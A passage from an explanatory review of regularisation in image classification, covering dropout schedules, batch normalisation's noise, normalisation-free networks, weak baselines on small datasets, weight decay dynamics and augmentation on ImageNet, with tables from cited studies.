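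The study is therefore better evidence about careless use than about small datasets. Hernández-García and König saw a milder version of the same problem. All-CNN's designers had not tuned its weight decay and dropout for CIFAR-100, and the network did clearly better on that dataset without them. Weight decay and dropout together added only 0.13 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.28 on CIFAR-100 for a Wide-ResNet with well-tuned settings and augmentation.

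### Dropout on ImageNet, early and late

Liu and colleagues also tested dropout on the whole of ImageNet. Their small networks had 5 to 20 million weights and included ViT-T, a tiny vision transformer; Mixer-S, which applies dense layers to image patches; and Swin-F, a transformer that compares patches within local windows. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Network | No dropout | 10% drop rate throughout | Dropout early in training only |
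|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.9 | 67.9 | 74.3 |
| Mixer-S | 71.0 | 67.1 | 71.3 |
| Swin-F | 74.3 | 71.6 | 74.7 |

Ordinary dropout lowered these networks' accuracy by three to six percentage points, but larger networks needed some form of dropout. Stochastic depth, a variant that skips whole blocks of layers at random, lowered ViT-T's accuracy from 73.9% to 72.6% but raised that of the much larger ViT-B from 77.0% to 81.6%, removing 20% of its errors. Both networks were trained on the same images, so the variety of the images cannot explain the difference. ViT-B's gain is also a counterexample to the idea that ImageNet makes added regularisation unnecessary, especially as the training already included mixup.

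The small gains from early dropout have a different cause. A network updates its weights using the gradient, the direction that most quickly lowers the loss on the current batch. Because a batch is a small sample, its gradient differs from that of the whole training set. Liu and colleagues measured the angle between the two. Dropout reduced this angle for roughly the first 1,000 steps and increased it after that. They describe this as a bias-variance tradeoff, in which dropout makes the batch gradient slightly wrong on average but less variable from batch to batch.

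Liu and colleagues switched dropout off after the first 50 epochs. This lowered ViT-T's final training loss from 3.443 to 3.394, so early dropout helped the network fit its training images better, whereas a regulariser usually makes the fit worse. Anything from 5 to 300 epochs of early dropout worked in a 600-epoch run. The benefit disappeared with batches of 8,192 images, which fits the explanation that early dropout helps by making the gradient more accurate, since large batches already do that. It also disappeared for ViT-B, which overfits. For networks that overfit, they recommend starting without the regulariser and switching it on later, which raised ViT-B's accuracy with stochastic depth from 81.6% to 82.3%.

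To decide which dropout schedule a network needs, "Dropout Reduces Underfitting" calls the network overfitting if ordinary dropout improves its accuracy and underfitting if it does not. This definition is practical, but applying it requires first training the network both with and without dropout.

The benefit of early dropout did not carry over to language models. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained three models with up to 1.4 billion weights on a single pass through their text. Models without dropout had a lower loss than those with dropout throughout or for only the first 35% of training. Ordinary dropout's harm is unsurprising when no example repeats, but the failure of early dropout is more puzzling because noisy gradients occur in a single pass too. One possible explanation comes from the two-layer model in *Analytic theory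 of dropout regularization*, where a well-chosen learning rate makes dropout unnecessary at the start of training. The ImageNet gains persisted when the learning rate rose to its full value more slowly or more quickly, but those experiments did not compare different full values at a fixed batch size.

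## Is the gain from batch normalisation a regularisation effect?

Dropout and CLOP are designed to limit overfitting, but Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015 largely to make deep networks easier to train. It raised test accuracy by 4 to 21 points on the three small datasets. This may be partly because it adds noise during training, when an image's activations depend on the other images in its batch. Experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet suggest that this noise limits overfitting, but its effect is only about one point in the closest comparisons. It is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 21-point gain on Imagewoof.

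### Training and test formulas

Suppose that a channel takes the values $x_1, \dots, x_m$ in a batch. During training, the layer computes their mean and variance, rescales each value and passes on $y_i$:

$$\mu_B=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}x_i,\qquad \sigma_B^2=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x_i-\mu_B)^2,\qquad y_i=\gamma\,\frac{x_i-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta.$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β along with its weights, so it can give the channel a different scale or mean.

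At test time, the layer replaces the batch's mean and variance with stored values $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\sigma^2$:

$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\bar\mu}{\sqrt{\bar\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta.$$

At inference, the mean and variance used in batch normalisation are usually moving averages collected during training, as *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) explains. The output for an image then no longer depends on the other images in its batch.

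### Where the noise comes from

A mean estimated from m independent values has a standard error of σ/√m, where σ is the channel's true standard deviation. That is 0.18σ for a batch of 32 and 0.06σ for a batch of 256. With batches of 32, an activation one standard deviation above the true mean might be normalised to 0.82 in one epoch and 1.18 in the next. The estimated standard deviation also varies, by about σ/√(2m) if the values are normally distributed.

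The strength of this noise depends on the batch size, not the dataset size. A fixed batch size, like a fixed drop rate, could therefore regularise too strongly when the dataset is large.

Convolutional layers average over every position in the image as well as over the batch. With 32 images and a 28 × 28 grid, each mean comes from 25,088 values. If these were independent, the noise would be only 0.006σ. But neighbouring positions often show the same patch of fur or sky, so their values are correlated. The earlier formula for augmented copies applies here too. With k positions per image and an average correlation of ρ between them, the batch is worth

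$$\frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent values. If ρ is 0.1, that is about 316 values, and the noise is 0.056σ. A convolutional layer with a batch of 32 would then be about as noisy as a dense layer with a batch of 316. Real correlations vary between channels, so this is only a rough guide.

### The case for easier optimisation

Ioffe and Szegedy argued that each update to the early layers changes the inputs of the later ones, which then have to readjust, and that batch normalisation helps by keeping those inputs more stable. In 2018, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues argued instead that batch normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change, so large updates are safer.

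In *Understanding Batch Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) attribute batch normalisation's faster training and better generalisation to the larger learning rates it allows. Without it, large updates could make activations grow uncontrollably with depth and cause the loss to diverge. They suggest that larger steps may also help a network avoid sharp minima, where small changes to the weights greatly increase the loss. Easier optimisation could therefore improve test accuracy even if the network already fits every training image without batch normalisation.

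Bertoin and Rachelson used the same learning rate with and without batch normalisation, so a higher setting cannot explain their gains. But the same setting can have different effects in the two networks. Doubling a filter's weights doubles its outputs, their mean and their standard deviation, so the normalised values stay the same. Only the direction of the weights matters, and a step of a given size turns a long weight vector less than a short one. *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2018) derives, for a one-layer model, an effective learning rate inversely proportional to the squared length of the weights. The derivation assumes ordinary gradient descent, whereas Bertoin and Rachelson used Adam. The shared learning rate may also have suited the normalised network better.

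### The case for regularisation by noise

Luo and colleagues also showed that batch noise acts like a penalty on γ. In a linear model with squared error, the noise in the standard deviation adds about γ²/(2m) to the expected loss. In simulations with 4,096 inputs and batches of 32, test errors closely matched this prediction. The penalty was much weaker than optimal, but the model still overfitted far less than without normalisation.

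By the same reasoning, noise in the mean adds γ²/m, for a total of 3γ²/(2m). By the earlier dropout formula, this noise in a linear layer is about as strong as dropping 4.5% of the inputs with a batch of 32, or 0.6% with a batch of 256. Deep networks normalise at many layers, so their total noise is larger, but it is still mild compared with the usual 50% dropout.

Several experiments show that the noise in batch statistics matters. When Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising the batch size from 128 to 1,024 lowered validation accuracy and widened the gap between training and validation loss. Adding 10% dropout after each block of layers recovered much of the lost accuracy. But larger batches also make the gradients less noisy, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of normalisation.

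Ghost batch normalisation avoids that problem by calculating the statistics on small parts of a large batch, while each weight update still uses the whole batch. Brock, De and colleagues (2021) note in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* that the method often improves test accuracy, which supports the noise explanation.

Luo and colleagues trained a network with batch normalisation until its weights barely changed. They then replaced the batch statistics with fixed stored values and continued training at a low learning rate. Training loss fell and validation loss rose. Easier optimisation early in training cannot explain this change, because the network had already finished its normal training.

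The study also tested weight normalisation, which rescales the weights instead of the activations and so has no batch noise. Adding dropout raised the accuracy of the weight-normalised network from about 90% to 93%, close to the result with batch normalisation. Another regulariser could therefore supply most of the difference between the two methods.

Normalisation might also limit overfitting without relying on noise. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) analyses a network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a small change in the input can change the output. When a layer's inputs have high variance, normalisation lowers this limit, and the reductions multiply across layers. The theory applies equally to normalisation methods that do not use batch statistics. If it describes real image classifiers well, batch normalisation could have a regularising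 effect that does not depend on batch size.

### Networks without normalisation on ImageNet

Removing normalisation is a useful test, provided that the network still trains well. In *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets*, Brock, De and Smith (2021) trained unnormalised networks well by scaling down the output of each block and standardising the weights of every filter, which keeps activations at a steady size when training begins.

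On ImageNet, these networks had higher training accuracy but lower test accuracy than ResNets with batch normalisation, as expected if removing batch normalisation removes a regulariser. Brock and colleagues then added stochastic depth, and dropout before the last layer. The table gives the median test accuracies, in per cent, of their 288-layer networks.

| Network | Without added regularisation | With dropout and stochastic depth |
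|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 78.1 | 79.5 |
| Batch normalisation | 78.8 | 79.5 |

Batch normalisation raised accuracy by 0.7 points without the added regularisers and made no difference with them. The 78.1% comes from only three runs, because training without batch normalisation collapsed in the other two. Batch normalisation thus also made training more reliable. A lower learning rate prevented the collapses too, but it reduced accuracy somewhat.

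Batch normalisation also made strong augmentation easier to use. RandAugment destabilised training in a related family of unnormalised networks, and adding a single batch normalisation layer after the first convolution fixed this. The added layer did not raise their test accuracy, so stable training and good generalisation are partly separate benefits.

The same group's later networks, NFNets, overfitted ImageNet heavily without explicit regularisation. Brock and colleagues therefore raised the dropout rate with network size, from 20% in the smallest version (72 million weights) to 50% in the largest (438 million). With this dropout and strong data augmentation, NFNets were slightly more accurate than versions with batch normalisation.

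They expected the extra regularisation to become unnecessary, or even harmful, with much more data. To test this, they trained ResNets of four sizes for ten epochs on 300 million labelled images and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The networks without normalisation were more accurate in all 12 comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.4 points. Batch normalisation had helped slightly when the networks were trained on ImageNet alone, so this reversal is what one would expect of a fixed-strength regulariser. But accuracy after fine-tuning also depends on how well each network adapts to the new data, so the experiment does not show that less noise in the first stage of training caused the difference.

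### Newer networks without normalisation

In more recent designs, removing normalisation does not always improve the fit to the training set. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaced layer normalisation in vision transformers with Derf, an S-shaped function that squashes large activations. Layer normalisation computes its statistics separately for each image patch, so it has no batch noise.

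On ImageNet, replacing normalisation with Derf raised test accuracy from 82.3% to 82.8% in a base-sized transformer and from 83.1% to 83.8% in a large one. Training loss, measured without augmentation after training had finished, also rose, from 0.262 to 0.268 in the base model and from 0.203 to 0.207 in the large one. Chen and colleagues suggest that Derf generalises better because it cannot adapt to the statistics of the activations. Here the replacement acted as the regulariser, whereas in the ResNets batch normalisation did.

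Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, found that the benefit of a similar function depended on the amount of data. In a language model with 64 million weights, the function cut validation loss by 27% with 1 million tokens (pieces of text) but raised it by 19% with 118 million. Results for larger models were less regular. On CIFAR-10, a small vision transformer reached 81.2% accuracy with the function and 72.4% with layer normalisation, but each was run only once.

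*Geometry, Not Statistics* (Zaied, 2026) has the closest comparison for convolutional networks. A ResNet-18 averaged 80.9% on CIFAR-100 with batch normalisation. It averaged 80.0% with a squashing function called SALU, and the same with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image. All three networks used the same activation function. Batch noise therefore added at most about a percentage point here, unless the replacements had other advantages that hid a larger effect. CIFAR-100 has as few training images per class as STL-10, but ten times as many classes.

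Results with very small batches show that more noise is not always better. The next table gives test accuracies in per cent. For ImageNet, Brock, De and Smith trained ResNet-50s for 15 epochs. The CIFAR-100 networks are Zaied's ResNet-18s, and the version without normalisation also has a different activation function.

| Dataset | Batch size | Batch normalisation | No normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
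| ImageNet | 1,024 | 70.9 | 69.9 |
| ImageNet | 8 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 55.7 | 69.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 | 82.2 | 83.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 67.9 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 1.1 | 76.2 |

With one image per batch, the batch-normalised network did no better than guessing among the 100 classes. Training statistics computed from small batches are unreliable, and they differ more from the stored averages that the network uses at test time.

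### When test images come from another source

Stored averages can reduce accuracy with large batches too, if the test images differ from the training images. When Bertoin and Rachelson tested small networks trained on MNIST on USPS digits, the plain network scored 81.6 ± 1.2% and the one with batch normalisation 65.6 ± 7.7%, though both had fitted their training set perfectly. Dropout also lowered accuracy, to 77.7%, while CLOP raised it to 91.2%. With 20 runs per method, chance is very unlikely to explain the 16-point loss from batch normalisation.

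Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on MNIST, and thicker pen strokes in USPS raise its mean to 2.3. The batch normalisation layer still subtracts 2 and divides by 0.1, so the normalised values average 3 instead of 0. The next layer receives inputs far outside the range it was trained on, and later normalisation layers can magnify the error again.

A plain network could in principle amplify the channel just as much, because batch normalisation with stored averages is only a fixed multiplication and shift. But batch normalisation automatically amplifies channels that vary little in the training data, whereas a plain network does so only if its weights happen to grow that way. The amplified channels may differ from run to run, which would help to explain the large spread.

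This explanation is plausible, but Bertoin and Rachelson did not test it. A simple check would be to recalculate the averages on unlabelled USPS images while leaving all the weights unchanged. If accuracy recovered, that would show the stored averages were the problem. Imagewoof's training and validation images come from the same source, so the stored averages should suit both.

### What explains the gain on Imagewoof?

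On Imagewoof, the plain VGG11 already fitted nearly every training image, so the 21-point gain from batch normalisation cannot have come from fitting more of them. It is therefore a regularisation effect in the broad sense that the network generalised better from the same images.

This doesn't show that batch noise caused the gain. The noise is equivalent to fairly light dropout, and removing batch normalisation from well-designed networks lowered accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 by about a point or less. Smaller datasets leave more room for improvement, but a twentyfold difference is hard to attribute to noise alone. Those networks also had other ways to keep activations stable, which the plain VGG11 lacked. Without batch normalisation, VGG11 probably reached a poor solution that happened to fit the training images, and batch normalisation led training to a better one. A similar benefit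 might explain why Opperman and colleagues found that batch normalisation helped only on image data, for which they used convolutional networks.

Group normalisation would help separate the explanations, because it stabilises activations without batch noise. If a VGG11 with group normalisation also reached about 72% on Imagewoof, batch noise would not be needed to explain the gain. If it stayed near 51% even with a well-chosen learning rate, noise would be the leading explanation. Tuning the plain network's learning rate would show how much of the gain came from a poor baseline. Until someone runs these comparisons, the 21-point gain is weak evidence that small datasets need more regularisation, since much of it may come from fixing a badly trained network.

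## Do the gains on small datasets survive careful tuning?

Many of the gains shrink, and some disappear. When researchers tuned an ordinary classifier as carefully as ten specialised methods for small datasets, only one of the ten still outperformed it. Much of the tuned classifier's accuracy came from very strong weight decay, so small datasets still needed regularisation, but rarely a new kind.

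### Why a weak baseline exaggerates a gain

Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the weight decay. Let $A_0(h)$ be the test accuracy of a plain network with settings h, and $A_1(h)$ its accuracy with a new regulariser. If researchers tune the new method but leave the plain network on default settings $h_0$, they report a gain of

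$$\max_h A_1(h) - A_0(h_0) = \Big[\max_h A_1(h) - \max_h A_0(h)\Big] + \Big[\max_h A_0(h) - A_0(h_0)\Big].$$

The first bracket is the gain over a well-tuned baseline, and the second is the gain the plain network would have had from tuning alone. The second bracket is never negative, so it can only inflate the result.

Default settings usually come from work on large datasets and tend to regularise small ones too weakly, so almost any extra regulariser helps. In the earlier shrinkage example, by contrast, adding a second penalty to the best one would make the estimate worse.

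Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2022), in *Image Classification with Small Datasets*, show the same effect with a Wide-ResNet and 500 CIFAR-10 images. They compared cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, with cosine loss, which depends only on the direction of the network's output, not its size. They tried eight learning rates and eight strengths of weight decay for each loss. The table gives the best test accuracy, in per cent, over all learning rates at three of the weight decay strengths.

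| Weight decay | Cross-entropy | Cosine loss | Apparent gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00014 | 46.2 | 53.5 | 7.3 |
| 0.0019 | 53.6 | 56.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.0072 | 58.2 | 57.1 | −1.1 |

Cosine loss looks much better than the standard loss at a weight decay close to the usual default of 0.0001, but it is slightly worse at the best weight decay. Björn Barz and Joachim Denzler, who also co-wrote the benchmark, had proposed cosine loss in 2020 after tuning the learning rate but not the weight decay.

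### Ten methods against a tuned classifier

The benchmark covers five datasets, including ciFAIR-10, a version of CIFAR-10 that replaces the 3.3% of test images that duplicated training images. The ten methods date from 2017 to 2021 and include new layers, new losses and a form of pretraining on the small dataset itself. Brigato and colleagues used a Wide-ResNet for ciFAIR-10 and a ResNet-50 for the other datasets, with basic augmentation suited to each, such as flipping images of birds but not images of handwriting.

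For each method and dataset, the researchers set aside about 40% of the training images for validation and tried 100 or 250 combinations of settings, stopping the weak ones early. They ran this search three times without using the test images, then retrained with the chosen settings on all the training images, for 30 final runs in total. The table gives the average accuracy over classes, in per cent, for the plain classifier and for Harmonic Networks, the only method that beat it.

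| Dataset | Content | Training images | Plain, default settings | Plain, tuned | Harmonic Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ciFAIR-10 | Ten kinds of object | 500 | 46.5 | 55.2 | 58.0 |
| CUB | 200 bird species | 5,994 | 53.2 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| ISIC 2018 | Seven skin conditions | 560 | 57.3 | 64.5 | 69.7 |
| EuroSAT | Ten types of land cover | 500 | 83.5 | 90.6 | 92.0 |
| CLaMM | Twelve medieval scripts | 600 | 48.1 | 70.2 | 77.3 |
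| Average | | | 57.7 | 70.2 | 74.0 |

Tuning the default classifier raised its score by 12.5 points on average. All ten methods would have shown average gains over the untuned classifier, ranging from 3.6 to 16.3 points. Only Harmonic Networks beat the tuned version on average, by 3.8 points, while the other nine scored 0.4 to 8.9 points lower.

Harmonic Networks, from 2019, build each filter from fixed wave patterns like those used in image compression, and learn only how to combine them. These patterns build some knowledge about images into the network, which may be why tuning a general penalty could not replace them. After further training at twice the resolution, Harmonic Networks lost their lead on the birds, scoring 80.5% to the plain classifier's 80.6%, but stayed 1.9 points ahead on the scripts.

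Brigato and colleagues also compared their results with those in the original publications where the network and image source matched. The table gives each method's advantage over the plain classifier, in percentage points.

| Method | Dataset | Published gain | Gain after tuning both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Hybrid Networks | CIFAR-10, 500 images | 8.2 | −1.3 |
| Harmonic Networks | CIFAR-10, 500 images | 6.2 | 2.8 |
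| Auxiliary Learning | CUB | 7.3 | −9.8 |
| Cosine loss | CUB | 15.7 | −3.9 |

Three of the methods scored within one percentage point of their published accuracies. Most of the change came from the baselines, which rose by 3 to 29 points. The comparison is inexact because the CIFAR-10 experiments used different random selections of images and slightly different test sets, but these differences could hardly explain the 29-point rise on the bird images.

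In the benchmark's settings for the tuned classifier, weight decay ranges from 0.002 to 0.06, roughly 20 to 600 times the default. The learning rates are far below the default of 0.1, and the batches hold only 8 to 25 images.

The benchmark did not test CLOP, mixup or ordinary dropout, so it gives no direct evidence about their gains. It may also slightly understate the performance of the specialised methods, because each had the same number of trials as the plain classifier but often more settings to tune. The search missed good settings for cosine loss on ciFAIR-10, where the method reached 52.4% although about 57% was possible.

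### Matching mixup with weight decay and a wider network

Brigato and Mougiakakou (2023), in *No Data Augmentation?*, built on the tuned classifier, again using 500 training images and the ciFAIR-10 test set. Despite the title, they kept flips and four-pixel shifts and left out only stronger augmentation. They changed the training in the cumulative steps below.

| Change | Test accuracy, in per cent |
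|---|---|
| Narrow 16-layer Wide-ResNet, settings chosen on validation images | 53.3 |
| Settings chosen from the length of the weight vector | 56.9 |
| No momentum | 58.1 |
| Network three times as wide | 62.8 |
| Network ten times as wide | 65.2 |
| 75,000 training steps instead of 25,000 | 65.9 |
| Network 22 times as wide | 66.5 |

The final result is about the same as the 66.2% that a Wide-ResNet had reached with mixup, and the 65.8% and 67.3% of two versions of ChimeraMix, which generates extra training examples by mixing features of existing images. The comparison between regularisers is unequal because those networks were only eight times as wide as the narrow one, and mixup might well improve the wider network too. But the same eight-times-wide design had scored only 58.2% with tuned settings and basic augmentation, so using it as the baseline would attribute a gain of eight points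 to mixup.

Widening the network helped more when weight decay was tuned. With 25,000 steps and the weakest weight decay, the widest network beat the narrowest by about three points. When each network used its best weight decay, the widest won by about seven. The widest network has 83 million weights for 500 images, so this fits the expectation that extra capacity makes regularisation more valuable.

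With so few images, the 75,000 steps took 1,500 epochs, whereas 90 epochs would have given only 4,500 steps. *Dataset Distillation via Drifting* (2026), which uses Imagenette and Imagewoof to test ways of condensing a dataset into a few images, also uses more epochs when there are fewer images. It trains a ResNet-18 for 1,500 epochs with 50 images per class and 3,000 epochs with one image per class.

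### How weight decay acts in a network with normalisation

In ordinary regression, a penalty on large weights limits which functions the model can fit. This explanation does not apply when a layer is followed by normalisation, such as batch normalisation, because then only the direction of the weights affects the output. Weight decay still matters because it changes how much each training step changes their direction.

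Let θ be the weights, g the gradient, α the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Without momentum, one step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\alpha\lambda)\,\theta_t - \alpha g_t.$$

Lengthening or shortening θ does not change the loss, so g is perpendicular to θ. By Pythagoras' theorem, the gradient step makes the weights longer, adding $\alpha^2\lVert g\rVert^2$ to their squared length. Weight decay makes them shorter, removing about $2\alpha\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. When the two effects balance, the angle of each turn, in radians, is about

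$$\frac{\alpha\lVert g\rVert}{\lVert\theta\rVert} \approx \sqrt{2\alpha\lambda}.$$

Strong weight decay therefore acts like a high learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.18, Brigato and Mougiakakou's ten-times-wide network reached 54.1% with a weight decay of 0.00005 and 65.2% with a weight decay of 0.0083. The formula gives turns of about 0.2 degrees for the weaker decay and 3 degrees for the stronger. The 0.2-degree figure is only a guide, because with so little decay the weights would hardly reach a balance before training ended.

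With larger turns, test accuracy fluctuated during training and settled late, but it ended higher. Turns can also be too large, and accuracy fell to 33.2% at the next weight decay tested, 0.023, and to chance at anything stronger. The best settings were right next to the ones that failed, as in the 2022 benchmark, so a cautious search could easily stop before reaching them.

The last layer has no normalisation after it, so weight decay works there in the usual way. It also works that way in every layer of the plain VGG11 that Bertoin and Rachelson used, and they did not report searching for the best settings. These experiments give reason to distrust that baseline, but they cannot show how much tuning would have improved it.

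The best setting also depends on the architecture. In *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data* (2026), a vision transformer trained on a reduced version of CIFAR-10 was considerably more sensitive to weight decay than a convolutional network was. Using the same value for both could make one look better only because that value suits it.

### Choosing settings with few validation images

Tuning needs images that the network did not train on, and a small dataset has few to spare. Brigato and Mougiakakou tried 100 combinations of learning rate and weight decay on the narrow network. The combination that did best on the validation images scored 52.5% on them and 53.3% on the test images. Another combination scored only 45.0% on the validation images but would have reached 59.8% on the test images.

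The validation scores are all multiples of half a point, which is consistent with a validation set of 200 images. With 200 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a 7.5-point difference between two settings is not very surprising among 100 settings. The 59.8% test accuracy is also somewhat inflated, because it is the best of 100 test scores.

Their alternative selects a network without using validation images. Among the networks that fit every training image, it picks the one with the shortest weight vector after the first epoch, which indicates strong weight decay combined with a high learning rate. This raised the narrow network's accuracy by 3.6 points. But they developed the rule by looking at test losses on this dataset, so it still needs to be tested on others.

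Imagenette has far more validation images, but Howard warns on its page that results can differ by about one point from run to run. If the standard deviation is one point and someone tries 20 useless changes with one run each, the best will look about 1.9 points better than the baseline's true accuracy. Because results vary between runs, Howard asks contributors to submit only results that beat the listed score more than 80% of the time, and to average five runs if they can.

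Averaging over several runs does not correct a badly tuned baseline. A contributor to the fast.ai forum thread *ImageNette/Woof Leaderboards* found that the standard training program divided the learning rate by four when it ran on a single GPU. Over ten runs of five epochs each on Imagenette, accuracy averaged 82.9% at the reduced rate and 85.4% at the intended one. A new method that had no effect would therefore have appeared to gain 2.5 points over that baseline if it was tested at the intended rate. The ten runs at the reduced rate ranged from 80.4% to 85.0%, so comparing one run of each could have given a very different gain.

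Significance tests don't rule out a poorly tuned baseline either. *Pairwise Learning Increases Data Efficiency in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that training on pairs of STL-10 images beat standard cross-entropy with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 labelled images, but not with 100. Over five runs, the differences were far larger than chance variation between runs would produce, but poor baseline settings could still explain them.

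### Imagenette, Imagewoof and wrong labels

The top 80-epoch entries on Howard's leaderboards date from 2020 and beat all of Bertoin and Rachelson's VGG11 models by a wide margin. Training for 200 epochs gave between 94.2% and 95.1% accuracy on Imagenette, at most 0.7 points more than 80 epochs, and between 87.2% and 90.4% on Imagewoof, which was no improvement.

The number of epochs can also decide whether augmentation appears to help. Howard advises that mixup tends to help only from about 80 epochs, and *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) reports a consistent result. An AI agent tuned a 100-class classifier with a limit of five minutes per training run, and heavy augmentation did badly because it needed more epochs than the limit allowed. The agent logged a rise in accuracy from 64.3% to 78.2% after it adopted a learning-rate schedule that climbs to a high peak and then falls. All its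 later changes together added three points.

Imagenette also has versions in which some training labels are deliberately wrong. The table gives the baseline's leaderboard accuracies, in per cent, on 128-pixel images.

| Epochs | 5% of labels wrong | 50% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.4 | 66.6 |
| 20 | 89.5 | 79.4 |
| 80 | 89.3 | 50.8 |
| 200 | 90.0 | 52.2 |

With half the labels wrong, training for 80 epochs instead of 20 lowered accuracy by nearly 29 points. Early in training, the network probably learns the patterns that most images of a class share. Later it memorises individual labels. If it then gives each new image the label of the most similar training images, it will be right only about half the time, which is close to the measured accuracy.

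Stopping early therefore helped more here than any regulariser did in the VGG experiments. A researcher who compared a new method with the 80-epoch baseline could report a very large gain, but most of it would disappear in a comparison with the 20-epoch baseline. Mixup's large advantage on CIFAR-10 with half the labels random, mentioned earlier, was also measured against a network trained to the end.

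Newer results on STL-10 are not always better. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025), a vision transformer trained from scratch for 300 epochs reached 60.5%, even with RandAugment, mixup and other strong augmentation. Warming it up first on procedurally generated data that contains no images raised this to 66.5%. Both figures are below the 66.8% of Bertoin and Rachelson's plain VGG9, and far below the 87.3% that DeVries and Taylor's Wide-ResNet reached in 2017 with cropping, flipping and cutout. Convolutional networks have built-in assumptions about images, and with 5,000 labels these seem to matter more than modern regularisers.

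### When a pretrained network matters more

The 2026 textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* includes a small experiment on telling cats from trucks in CIFAR-10, with 40 training images of each. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Method | Validation accuracy | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 78.8 | 100.0 |
| Augmentation | 80.6 | 100.0 |
| Weight decay | 75.9 | 94.6 |
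| Dropout | 77.9 | 100.0 |
| All three | 82.3 | 100.0 |

The textbook's text reports a modest improvement from dropout, but its table shows a small loss. With only three runs, a difference of a point or two means little. Weight decay raised accuracy from 72.7% to 84.0% on a toy task with 12 drawings but lowered it on the photographs, even at a fifth of the strength, so a setting that suits one small dataset may not suit another.

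The three regularisers together added 3.5 points. Pretraining made a much bigger difference for the same two classes with only 15 training images each. A network trained from scratch averaged 63.6%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points between runs. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, with only a new last layer to train, averaged 98.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Part of this advantage is unfair, according to the textbook, because ImageNet already contains cats and trucks.

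Longer training closes only part of the gap between networks with and without pretraining. *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (2026) compared the two using EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network. After 20 epochs, the pretrained version led by 5.4 points on CIFAR-10, 14.9 on CIFAR-100 and 20.7 on Tiny ImageNet. Training the other version for 100 epochs closed between 15% and 39% of the gap. Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, which inflates the gain from pretraining on that dataset.

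Pretraining helps less when the new images look less like ImageNet's photographs. Brigato and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, with settings tuned as before, on the three datasets in their benchmark that are not natural photographs. The pretrained network beat the best network trained from scratch by 6.2 points on skin conditions but lost by 2.0 points on medieval scripts. On satellite images it won by 2.2 points, even though it could use only three of the 13 colour bands.

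Pretraining on ImageNet can give much worse results when the images differ even more from ImageNet's. In *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation* (2026), which classifies microscope images, a network trained from scratch with few labels reached 45.7%, while one pretrained on ImageNet images and their labels reached only 27.1%. Two of the five pretrained runs with the fewest labels failed to converge, which may explain much of the gap. Pretraining on ImageNet without labels raised the score to 58.8%, and pretraining on the embryo images themselves, also without labels, worked best.

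## Does ImageNet still need augmentation?

ImageNet classifiers still need augmentation. A standard network trained on ImageNet with augmentation scored 13 percentage points higher than the same network trained without it. Small gains such as CLOP's 0.15 points don't show that augmentation is unnecessary, because they were measured on top of augmentation already in use. The benefit of adding more augmentation depends on how long the network trains, and average accuracy can rise even when accuracy on particular classes falls.

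### Training without augmentation

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on ImageNet with and without its usual regularisers. Accuracies are in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

| Augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
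| Yes | Yes | Yes | 92.18 | 77.84 | 14.34 |
| Yes | No | No | 92.33 | 72.95 | 19.38 |
| No | No | Yes | 90.60 | 67.18 | 23.42 |
| No | No | No | 99.53 | 59.80 | 39.73 |

Augmentation alone removed a third of the errors and halved the generalisation gap. This contradicts the literal form of Bertoin and Rachelson's conjecture, that ImageNet's variety removes the need for augmentation altogether. Dropout and weight decay together added 4.9 points on top of augmentation, so those regularisers were not redundant on ImageNet either.

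Part of the loss in accuracy came late in training. The network without any regulariser peaked at 63.16% before falling to 59.80%, and the one with only weight decay peaked at 72.57% before falling to 67.18%. Stopping at the peak would have brought the network with weight decay within half a point of the one with only augmentation. These peaks somewhat overstate performance, because finding them requires looking at the test accuracy. Even so, the network with only augmentation finished almost ten points above the unregularised network's peak.

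A network can also memorise ImageNet, despite its size and variety. When Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced all of its labels with random ones, Inception v3 still learned 95.20% of them, and 91.18% with dropout and weight decay. The random labels had no relation to the images, so the network could only have memorised them.

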